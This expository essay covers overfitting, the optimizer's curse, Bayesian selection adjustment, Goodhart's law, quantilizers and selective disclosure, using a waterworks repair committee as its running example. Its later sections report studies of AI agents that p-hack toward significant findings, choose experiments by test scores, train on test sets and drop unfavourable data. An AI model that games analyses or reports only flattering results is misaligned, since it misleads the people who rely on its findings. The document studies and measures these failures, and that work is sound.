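The line misses every reading, but its forecast for the fifth month is off by only 1, while the forecast from the cubic, which fits every reading exactly, is off by 15. The cubic also predicts that the bearing will be less worn in the fifth month than in the fourth, even though wear can't reverse. The analyst who chose the cubic has *overfitted*, meaning he treated the gauge's errors as facts about the bearing.

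Hitchcock and Sober use a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a type of curve will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of that type gives to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable coefficients. If the gauge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one thousandth, the line scores −3.6 and the cubic −4.0, omitting a shared constant. The line's estimated predictive accuracy is therefore slightly higher, even though the cubic fits the existing data better.

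Overfitting is a fault in the method that produces the curves more than in any single curve. An analyst who always chooses the closest fit will tend to produce curves that forecast badly, even if one of them happens to be right. A reviewer who sees only the stated hypothesis, such as "wear follows the load with a delay", can't tell how many adjustments the analyst tried.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare two scientists with the same data. Penny built her theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicted the rest, while Annie had all of it when she built hers. If a reviewer can see both theories and calculate their scores, it makes no further difference that Penny predicted some of the data. If the reviewer can't, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit, but Annie's close fit isn't. Hitchcock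 and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation, which is fitting a theory to data already known, is defective only when the methods used fail to guard against overfitting.

Annie also has an advantage, because she used more data. If both scientists are careful, her theory should be more accurate. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that any advantage of prediction is modest and limited to special circumstances, and that accommodating more data can often outweigh it.

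Douglas and Magnus add that the argument from overfitting applies mainly to the step from readings to the pattern behind them. The adjustable parts of a hypothesis are harder to count when it is stated in words. Chemists once thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some things turned out to get heavier as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Any reviewer can see that this is contrived, but Lipton, van Fraassen's critic, argued that authors are poor judges of how contrived their own repairs are. Where the reviewer can't judge either, learning that someone made the repair to rescue a theory is a reason for suspicion.

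### Data that set a hypothesis's details

John Worrall thinks that the history of a hypothesis matters only as a clue to its logical relation to the data. In his example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the lamp through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands on a screen and calculate the wavelength from them. If light is a wave, the bands support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength, but they don't support the wave theory itself. If the theory with that wavelength also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory too.

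Planets provide another example. Seen from the Earth, they occasionally seem to stop and move backwards. Copernicus's theory implies this, because the Earth and the other planets overtake each other as they circle the sun. Ptolemy's theory, which put the Earth at the centre, could match the same observations only if astronomers added extra circles and adjusted their sizes. So the backward motion supports Copernicus's central idea, but not Ptolemy's. For Worrall, this depends on whether Copernicus needed the observations to fill in the details of his theory, not on whether he was thinking of them when he devised it.

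In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher's view is an imperfectly formulated version of his own, and that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. His argument is persuasive when a reviewer can inspect how the theory works. The analyst might show the committee that dirty lubricant would make failures cluster after every oil delivery, and the committee could check that he didn't need the log to derive this. But a bare list of 100 coin tosses has no general theory behind it and no details to fill in. Maher's account does better here, because the reviewer can inspect only the record of the person who wrote the list.

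### Lange's altered coin and Howson's denial

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, and both people say that the hundredth will continue the pattern. The predictor's forecast now deserves little or no more confidence than the other person's, although one predicted the first 99 tosses and the other copied them. Lange concludes that prediction in itself was not what mattered in the original example. The random-looking list there seemed to be an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims joined together so that confirming some of them gives no support to the rest, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number". The predictor's success suggested that something unnoticed tied his list together, whereas in Lange's version the connection is plain to see without it.

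The analyst could easily produce an arbitrary conjunction, for example by attributing the March breakdowns to dirt, the June ones to a misaligned shaft and the August ones to excess load. This would account for all eleven failures but give the committee no basis for predicting later ones.

Lange's example doesn't refute Maher, however. In Maher's calculation, the chance of heads on the next toss is p + (1 − p)δ, where p is the chance that the person has a special method and δ is the chance that the prediction is right even without one. In the original example δ is 1/2, so a rise in p makes a large difference. If the alternating pattern makes δ 99%, the predictor's record can add at most one percentage point, even if it makes the reviewer completely confident in the predictor.

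Colin Howson denied that the origin of a hypothesis matters at all, arguing only from the hypotheses' prior probabilities. His example is again Mercury. Newton's theory can account for the planet's extra shift if the sun is flattened by the right amount. Suppose a reviewer gives general relativity and Newton's theory 10% each before considering Mercury, and thinks ten possible amounts of flattening are equally likely, only one of which fits. The version of Newton's theory with that amount starts at 1%. It and general relativity both imply the observed shift, so the observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and general relativity stays ten times as probable. The accommodating theory is less probable only because it includes an additional assumption, which the reviewer can take into account without knowing who proposed either theory or when.

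John Maynard Keynes had made a similar point in 1921. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and he thought the support came from this reason rather than from the timing. If the hypothesis was just a lucky guess, he wrote, proposing it before seeing the data "adds nothing whatever to its value".

Maher's calculation also makes no distinction between prediction and accommodation once the reviewer is sure that the predictor is guessing. But Howson's unequal priors can't explain the coin example, because both people assert the same hypothesis. The reviewer in that example doesn't know whether the predictor had a good reason, and the predictor's success is the only sign that he did.

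### When accommodation is the better sign

In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén argues that accommodation can also count in a hypothesis's favour, because it makes fraud less likely. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. That motive is absent if the scientist hasn't yet formed a hypothesis and can fit one to whatever data turn up.

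Dellsén's examples include Andrew Wakefield's study linking a childhood vaccine to autism, in which Wakefield claimed that eight of twelve children showed symptoms within three days of vaccination, when only one had. Scientists can also distort results unintentionally. In the early 1900s, over 40 French scientists reported reproducing René Blondlot's observations of "N-rays", a form of radiation that doesn't exist. Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity predicted three yellow peas for every green one, and he reported 3.01. The statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified most of Mendel's data, though he suspected an assistant. In surveys of scientists, about 2% admit to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% say they know of colleagues who have.

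To include doubts about data, Dellsén uses a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new probability of H = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not-D) × new P(not-D)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 80% if the reported data are accurate and 20% if they aren't. A reviewer who is 98% sure of data the hypothesis was fitted to should give it a probability of 79%, while one who is only 90% sure of data it predicted should give it 74%. Dellsén doesn't claim that this advantage of fitting always outweighs the advantages of prediction. He thinks both usually apply, with no obvious way to tell which is greater.

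The argument is sound, but it assumes that people who accommodate data have no stake in how the data turn out. The pump's manufacturer may have no detailed hypothesis and still want the log to show that the operators were at fault. Dellsén grants that the advantage disappears for reviewers who collected the data themselves. It should also shrink if someone with no stake in the result collected the data.

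### What to ask about how a hypothesis was built

A committee reading the analyst's sheet should ask which breakdowns he knew about and which parts of each explanation he based on them. If he used all eleven dates to choose eleven adjustable quantities, the explanation's agreement with those dates is almost no evidence for it. The committee should also ask how likely his procedure was to produce such a good fit if the explanation were false. That likelihood is low for the teacher's average but high for a cubic through four points. The committee should also find out who kept the log and whether that person knew what the analyst hoped to find.

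These questions can still matter when the committee has the complete hypothesis and the complete data. If it can calculate Akaike's score for itself, or trace which details each observation settled, the author's methods and motives add little. But in Maher's example the reviewer has the whole list and all 99 results, and the list's origin still matters because nothing in it connects the hundredth toss to the others. So the reviewer must also understand why the untested part of the hypothesis should follow from the tested part. An engineer's hunch about this bearing may depend on experience that she can't put into words, and a correct prediction is then the best evidence the committee will get that the experience is worth trusting.

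### Preregistration

Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the result. A more common version is *hypothesising after the results are known*, or HARKing, in which researchers find a pattern in their data and write it up as though they had set out to test for it. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, including nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who presented one of them as a prediction would be claiming the credit due to Maher's predictor, despite having seen the results first, as Maher's other subject had.

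Even a small chance that a claimed prediction was made after the results were known can greatly weaken it as evidence. Suppose somebody claims to have correctly predicted ten coin tosses. If the claim is certainly honest, the likelihood ratio favoring a reliable method over guessing is 1,024. If 5% of guessers would look at the results first and then claim to have predicted them, the chance of hearing such a claim from a guesser rises from about 0.1% to 5.1%, and the ratio falls to about 20. With a prior of one in a thousand, the probability of a reliable method is then 2% instead of 51%. Claiming 99 correct tosses would leave the ratio at about 20, because a dishonest guesser can copy 99 results as easily as ten.

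*Preregistration* can rule this out. Before seeing the data, researchers file a dated document with a registry, stating their hypothesis, how they will collect and analyse the data, and which cases they will exclude. Readers can later compare the published paper with the document. The engineer could do the same by giving the committee a sealed note before the mechanic opens the bearing.

The note has to be specific. "Something electrical may be involved" would be consistent with almost any finding, whereas "evenly spaced grooves across the track" could easily turn out to be wrong. It also has to be the only note she wrote, or the committee has to see all of them. Preregistration doesn't prevent fraud, and Dellsén's argument implies that it may increase the temptation, since it publicly commits researchers to a result. Having someone else make the measurements would help. Registering a hypothesis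 also doesn't make it more plausible. Researchers can still explore their data freely, as long as they label what they find as a new hypothesis.

The analyst can't preregister anything about breakdowns already in his log. But if he hasn't read it yet, the committee can give him six of the eleven and keep back the other five. He builds his explanations from the six and writes down what they imply about the other five before he sees them. He has to work without nearly half his data, so he should afterwards use all eleven to revise whichever explanation does best. Testing the revised version would require a twelfth breakdown.

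## Picking the best-scoring candidate out of many

Holding back five breakdowns protects the committee only if the analyst tests just a few explanations on them. Suppose he writes a hundred explanations from the first six breakdowns and recommends whichever best predicts the other five. If each prediction is yes or no and every explanation does no better than a coin flip, about three will still get all five right. He didn't fit any explanation to those five breakdowns, but choosing among a hundred gave him about as much freedom to match them as fitting would have.

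### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in decisions based on estimated values, such as a company's choice among investments. In the *optimizer's curse*, the candidate with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This happens because a candidate is more likely to come top if its value was overestimated.

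In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three candidates each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. With ten candidates the average is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

Candidates usually differ in true value, so the best one often scores highest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values.

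| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1, because of an error in its simulation. The curse therefore fades more slowly as the gap grows than the paper suggested, and a decision maker can be quite likely to choose correctly and still expect too much.

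If the waterworks must pay for one of three repairs, and the estimates of their benefits are equally reliable, the repair with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The curse becomes a problem when the committee compares that estimate with something outside the set, such as the repair's cost or the option of doing nothing.

### Correcting the winning score

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayes' theorem, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The committee needs a prior for how much the true values of such repairs vary. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

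prior average + w × (score − prior average)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If both variances are 1, w is one half. The committee should then believe half of whatever a score claims above the average.

The table assumes a prior average of zero. Scores now vary both because the candidates differ and because the scoring has error, so their variance is 2 and their standard deviation is about 1.41. This makes the top score about 1.41 times as high as when all the candidates were equal.

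| Number of candidates | Top score if all are worth 0 | Top score if true values have variance 1 | True value of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

On average, the best-scoring of a hundred candidates is worth only half its score, but that is still far more than the average of zero for a candidate chosen at random.

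The correction can also change which candidate wins. Suppose a hurried consultant gives one repair a score of 3, with an error variance of 4, and a careful consultant gives another repair 1.5, with an error variance of 0.25. The first score shrinks to one fifth of its value, or 0.6, and the second to four fifths, or 1.2, so the second repair now ranks higher. A committee that ranks repairs by raw score favours those with less certain estimates.

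When the prior is unknown, the scores can help estimate it. If a hundred scores have a variance of about 2, and repeated measurements show an error variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that two groups applied this kind of *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis to the problem within a year of each other. The method works poorly for a committee with five candidates, because five scores are too few to estimate the variance well.

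### Many candidates or many tests

Whether a reviewer should distrust a winning score more when it beat more rivals depends on what the generator repeated.

Suppose a contractor tries a hundred different repairs once each and shows the committee the one with the highest score, 3.5. With the prior above, the committee should estimate its true value at 1.75, the same estimate it should make if the contractor had tried only that repair and got the same score. The other ninety-nine scores depend on the other repairs and their own errors, so they provide no information about this one. The winner of a larger set does fall further short of its score on average, but only because winners of larger sets tend to have higher scores, and the formula already subtracts more from a higher score.

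Now suppose the contractor tries one repair a hundred times and shows only the best result, which is again 3.5. Even an average repair would have a best result of about 2.5 in a hundred trials, so this 3.5 is much less impressive.

| What the contractor did | Estimated true value after a score of 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Tried one repair once | 1.75 |
| Tried 100 different repairs once each, showed the best | 1.75 |
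| Tried one repair 10 times, showed the best result | 1.4 |
| Tried one repair 100 times, showed the best result | 0.85 |

He has also wasted most of his evidence. The committee could have used the average of all hundred results to estimate the repair's value to within about a tenth of a unit.

Police who search a DNA database test each person once. Critics have compared such a search to tossing twenty coins repeatedly until all of them land heads, but the comparison doesn't fit because the coin tosses are repeated tests of the same thing.

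However, the number of candidates can matter through the prior. A contractor who produces a hundred ideas in an afternoon may have worse ones, on average, than one who spends the afternoon on three. If so, the number is evidence about how he works, and the committee should start from a lower prior average.

One example of repeated testing comes from *A/B experiments*, in which companies show two versions of a product to different groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps employees analyse these experiments. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days. Some employees asked it whether the new version had a statistically significant advantage in any seven-day period, and it occasionally found one. Each choice of days is another test of the same product, and the agent makes each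 extra test almost effortless.

### The dispute over selection in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have argued over whether Bayesians should ever adjust for selection. According to Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, the classical answer is no. Philip Dawid explained in 1994 that a posterior probability already takes account of all the data, including the data on which the selection was based, so "no further adjustment for selection is required". Daniel Yekutieli replied in 2012 that this depends on how the selection works.

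Suppose half of all repairs work, and a trial succeeds 80% of the time for a repair that works and 20% of the time for one that doesn't. A contractor tries a hundred different repairs once each and reports only those that succeeded. About 40 of the 50 good repairs succeed, along with 10 of the 50 bad ones, so a repair he reports has an 80% chance of working. A second contractor picks one repair, tries it until a trial succeeds, and reports only that trial. He would eventually have got a success whether or not the repair worked, so its chance of working stays at 50%.

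Yekutieli's general rule covers both contractors. Write θ for the true value of whatever the reviewer is judging. Among results that reach the reviewer, the probability of the data given θ is

P(data | θ) / P(shown | θ)

because the selection rule removes the other results. When the generator draws a new candidate for every test, selection also changes which candidates reach the reviewer, and the prior becomes proportional to P(θ) × P(shown | θ). Multiplying the two cancels P(shown | θ) and leaves the ordinary posterior. If the generator keeps testing one candidate until it gets a result worth showing, the prior stays at P(θ), nothing cancels, and the adjustment remains.

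Rasines and Young adapt an example of Yekutieli's in which a university admits students whose exam grade exceeds a threshold. Estimating each admitted student's ability from their grade requires no adjustment, but estimating the average ability of the whole population from the same grades does, because the low grades are missing.

Dawid's argument is sound for a person who has all the data. If the second contractor reported that his repair had failed five times before it succeeded, the committee would divide the odds by 4 for each failure, multiply them by 4 for the success, and get 1 to 256. It wouldn't need to know that he had stopped at the first success. But the committee usually sees only what the contractor shows it. Its evidence is then that he showed a success, and the probability of that depends on his selection rule. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer in both cases if the committee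 applies it to the evidence it actually received.

Dawid also noticed a paradox. A Bayesian who knows little about θ often chooses a very wide prior, and the results then closely match those of ordinary statistical methods, which are misleading after selection. Dawid attributed this to the prior. In the formula for correcting a score, a prior variance of 100 and an error variance of 1 make w about 0.99, so the committee would estimate the value of a repair that scored 3.5 at almost 3.5. This seemingly noncommittal prior implies that most repairs are much better or much worse than average, so a score of 3.5 is not unusual. If that assumption is wrong, a committee that has selected the repair with the highest score is likely to overestimate its value badly.

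Rasines and Young recommend making the adjustment in general, since it is often unclear which kind of selection took place. In one of their simulations, θ has a standard normal prior, the errors have a variance of 0.2, and the reviewer sees only positive estimates. Unadjusted 90% intervals contain θ 90% of the time when averaged over the prior, but far less often when θ is low, for example −0.5, a value that produces a positive estimate only 13% of the time. With the adjusted intervals, coverage varies much less with θ. But for the contractor who tried a hundred different repairs, the adjustment would lower the estimated chance that a listed repair works from the correct 80% to 50%, discarding his evidence. A reviewer should therefore first find out, if possible, what the generator did.

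### AI systems that choose among their own results

An *AI scientist system* is software in which language models propose a hypothesis, run experiments and write a paper. Such a system can run many experiments and report one, usually without showing the reader the rest. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to report.

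Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They use the *training* data to build versions of a model, the *validation* data to choose among them, and the *test* data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works. If they use the test data to choose a version, its test score tends to overstate how well that version works, because of the optimizer's curse.

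Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. For each of 20 research projects, they collected five experiments with a clear order from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set by reversing only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose from each version ten times per project, which made 200 choices for each column of the table.

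| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

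A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way from both versions. Both systems' choices shifted, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores about half the time. But the reversed sets are artificial, and a model that does well in validation and badly on the test might make a careful human suspicious too. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper, where the three scores mostly agree. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites the audit, along with another study, for the claim that such systems manipulate their statistics frequently and without human direction. That claim is stronger than the audit supports. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data or deliberately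 reported only the more flattering measure of success.

They also asked a language model to detect this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. It was right 53.5% of the time when it read only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 70% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code. The logs include the losing experiments, which the paper leaves out.

The two systems ran on models that are now old, and researchers have since tested newer agents in different experiments. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a report by Rank and colleagues that coding agents told to improve a small language model sometimes trained it on the test set, which neither of Luo's systems did. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, and asked for one "compelling,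 defensible finding". Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, is 0.05 or below. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99 datasets.

The data recorded nine outcomes at two dates. If those 18 measurements were independent, testing each once and reporting the best result would produce a significant effect about 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna's figure therefore suggests that it also searched through subgroups or different ways of doing the calculation. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, but human researchers face the same pressure.

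An agent has one advantage over a human analyst, which is that anyone can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how the agent's selection depends on the data. They draw many smaller samples from the dataset and divide them into samples where the reported analysis looks at least as good as it originally did and samples where it looks worse. They then run a fresh agent on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If the original p-value is p, and the agent repeats its choice in a fraction a of the favourable samples and b of the unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

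p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Bayes' theorem again gives the probability of such a small p-value, if there is no effect, *given that the agent reported this analysis*. In one case, GPT-6-Luna had analysed survey data from 46 countries and found that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to want the government to support the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.012. According to its log, it had tried six questions about welfare and chosen this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.030, which weakens the support for the result but doesn't overturn it.

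When the simulated programme had no effect, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected this 79% of the time, while the corrected test found a significant effect only about half the time. Researchers who can specify the analysis beforehand, as in preregistration, therefore miss fewer real effects.

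### Goodhart's law and heavy-tailed errors

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once they select by it. The optimizer's curse is a mild case. When errors are normally distributed, the winner is worth less than its score, but a higher score still means a better candidate, so searching through more candidates always helps. In 2023 Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa found that whether Goodhart's law becomes catastrophic depends on how often very large errors occur.

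Errors have *heavy tails* if enormous ones are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A misplaced decimal point, for example, can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. In the table, true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed errors have the density 2 / [π(1 + x²)²], which also has a variance of 1, so they differ from the normal errors only in shape.

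| Score | Estimated true value with normal errors | Estimated true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a candidate's expected true value rises with its score up to about 3 and then falls. A candidate can score 10 because its true value is high, its error is large, or both. A heavy-tailed error of 10 or more has a probability of about one in 5,000, while a true value of even 5 has a probability of less than one in three million. Almost every candidate that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary one with a very large error. If the committee picked the top scorer out of a million candidates, the winner's true value would average about 3.4 with normal errors but less than 0.1 with heavy-tailed ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

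The argument reverses if the true values have heavier tails than the scoring errors, because very high scores then come mostly from very good candidates. This may well be true of research directions, a few of which are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one. A reviewer who doesn't know which tail is heavier can't tell whether a very high score reflects a very good candidate or a scoring error without checking it another way.

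Selection can be harmful in practice. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had language models propose claims about how changes to a machine-learning system would affect its accuracy, and checked every claim against existing, complete tables of results. An automatic optimizer revised the instructions and procedures for producing claims, keeping revisions that raised another language model's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three claim-writing models, while the share of claims that were true fell by 46% to 68%. This result comes from a single run of the optimizer, and Yang and Shi did not test for heavy tails. The optimizer also changed what the generator produced, which can do more harm than picking the top of a fixed list.

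### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to limit the damage when nobody knows how a score goes wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a machine tasked with making money on the stock market, which takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a generator that people already trust, ranks the generator's possible outputs by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. With q at 0.1, it draws from the top tenth.

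The guarantee takes three steps to prove. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted generator proposes plan a, and let h(a) be the harm the plan would do, which is never negative.

1. Plans in the top fraction q together have probability q, so drawing only from them multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. Plans below the cutoff get probability zero.
2. So the quantilizer picks any plan a with probability at most D(a) / q.
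3. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all plans, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the generator's own expected harm.

Suppose one in 10,000 of an engineer's plans would flood a town. If a committee draws at random from the best tenth of her plans, the chance of a flood is at most one in 1,000. But a machine that searched every plan she could conceivably write for the one with the highest estimated savings might be certain to choose one that floods the town, if the estimate ignored floods.

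Taking the best of n plans from the same engineer has a similar guarantee. A plan a can be chosen only if it is among the n, which has probability at most n × D(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single plan drawn from her. A committee that picks its favourite of twenty proposals therefore risks at most twenty times the expected harm of adopting one at random. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a random draw from the top 1% is worth about 1.2 on average, far more than the top-scoring candidate out of a million.

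The bound is useful only if the generator's own expected harm is small, because the bound is 1/q times that harm. If one plan in a hundred is disastrous and those plans have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will always choose a disaster, which is consistent with the bound. The committee must also draw from everything the generator produces. If somebody has already removed the dull plans, the bound depends on the average harm of the remaining plans, which may be higher.

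Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a project involves ten decisions and the committee picks from the top tenth each time, a given sequence of ten choices can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as when the engineer made them herself. A harm that no single step causes could then go from very unlikely to likely. For example, a series of small savings could together leave the pumping station without a spare. Applying the quantilizer once to complete ten-step plans limits the factor to 10.

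The generator must also keep behaving as it did when people learned to trust it. If an engineer finds out how the committee scores plans and starts writing hers to score well, she changes D, and the committee can no longer use the harm her old plans did to predict the harm her new ones will do.

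## Proposers with aims of their own

An engineer who learns how the committee scores plans may also start choosing which of her results to show it. Economists have studied such choices since around 1980, mostly in what sellers tell buyers. In their simplest models, the proposer wants something from the reviewer, the reviewer knows this, and the proposer can stay silent but can't lie.

### Silence as bad news

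A contractor offers the waterworks a new kind of bearing. He has a laboratory report giving the chance that the bearing will cure the fault. Before the test, that chance was equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The committee can check any report he shows, and he wants the members to think as highly of the bearing as possible.

If contractors in his position always kept quiet, the committee would give a silent one the average, 60%. A contractor with a report of 80% or 100% would then do better by showing it. But once those contractors show their reports, a silent one must have 20%, 40% or 60%, which average 40%, so a contractor with 60% shows his too. The committee then gives a silent contractor 30%, and a contractor with 40% shows his. Only a contractor with 20% is left, so the committee can infer his figure from his silence.

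Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman worked out one version. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives another, in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. The committee learns everything without demanding the report, even though the contractor cares only about the sale. This works only if showing the report costs him nothing and the committee knows he has one, can recognise false reports, and follows every step of the reasoning.

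### Proposers who may have nothing to show

The last condition often fails. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation was that investors don't know whether a manager has the information.

Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the contractor had the bearing tested. The table repeats the earlier steps and compares what the committee should conclude from the contractor's silence in the two cases.

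| Reports that contractors keep back | Estimate after silence, if he certainly has a report | Estimate after silence, if there is a 50% chance that he has one |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 60% | 60% |
| 20%, 40% and 60% | 40% | 52.5% |
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 51% |
| 20% only | 20% | 53% |

In the last column, unravelling stops at the third row. A contractor with a 40% report hides it, because the committee will give him 51% if he says nothing. Contractors who never ran a test also get 51%, though their bearings are worth 60% on average, because the committee can't tell them from contractors who are hiding a poor result. If the committee were 90% sure that a contractor had a report, he would hide only a result of 20%.

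A test that sometimes fails to give an answer has the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows his product is poor stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller whose findings were inconclusive. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe how outside news can lead such a proposer to reveal that he had been withholding information. If the news makes investors expect the worst, a manager with moderately bad information gains by releasing it.

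The committee may therefore gain more by finding out which tests exist than by asking for their results, because the contractor has a reason to show a report once the committee knows it exists. The committee could refuse to consider any test that the contractor hadn't registered before the laboratory began it.

### Filtered evidence

Proposers usually have many facts and can choose which to show. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a coin that lands on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Somebody tosses it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to mention. Three possible rules for choosing them give very different answers.

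| The speaker's rule | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chose those three tosses beforehand and would have reported them whatever they were | 89% |
| Picks three heads at random, and says nothing if there are fewer than three | 59% |
| Names every toss that was heads | 6% |

Under the last rule, the other seven tosses must have been tails. The speaker's rule is part of the evidence, as in the Monty Hall problem.

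Yudkowsky's main example is a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. His earlier essay *The Bottom Line* argues that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. The facts the arguer finds are still evidence, though, because it is usually harder to make a good case for an empty box.

In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's opinion should change as the arguer talks. To put numbers on this, suppose that a repair that works has three, four or five facts in its favour, with equal probability, while one that doesn't has one, two or three, and that a contractor lists them all. The committee starts out thinking the repair is 50% likely to work. Hearing a second fact raises the probability to 60%, and a third raises it to 75%, because a repair with more facts in its favour is more likely to work. If the contractor then says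 "therefore" and stops, the committee learns only that there is no fourth fact, and the probability falls back to 50%.

A favourable result can even count against the proposal. The website note *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as draws from a normal distribution, and the listener sees only the better ones. The same can happen with the repair scores from the optimizer's curse, where true values average 0 and both the true values and the errors have a variance of 1. If a contractor has tested one repair ten times and shows only his best score, 1, the committee should lower its estimate from 0 to about −0.4, because an average repair would have had a best score of about 1.5.

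Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome argument. A committee that already knows the best arguments for its own view has no reason to imagine that the other side has concealed more of them. The reviewer also has to know which side the arguer is on. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the owner of the other box could pay the arguer to argue badly on purpose.

### When selected results tell more than random ones

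A reviewer is sometimes better off with selected results than with random ones. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results picked at random, and shows that either can be more informative, depending on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the selected results are more informative.

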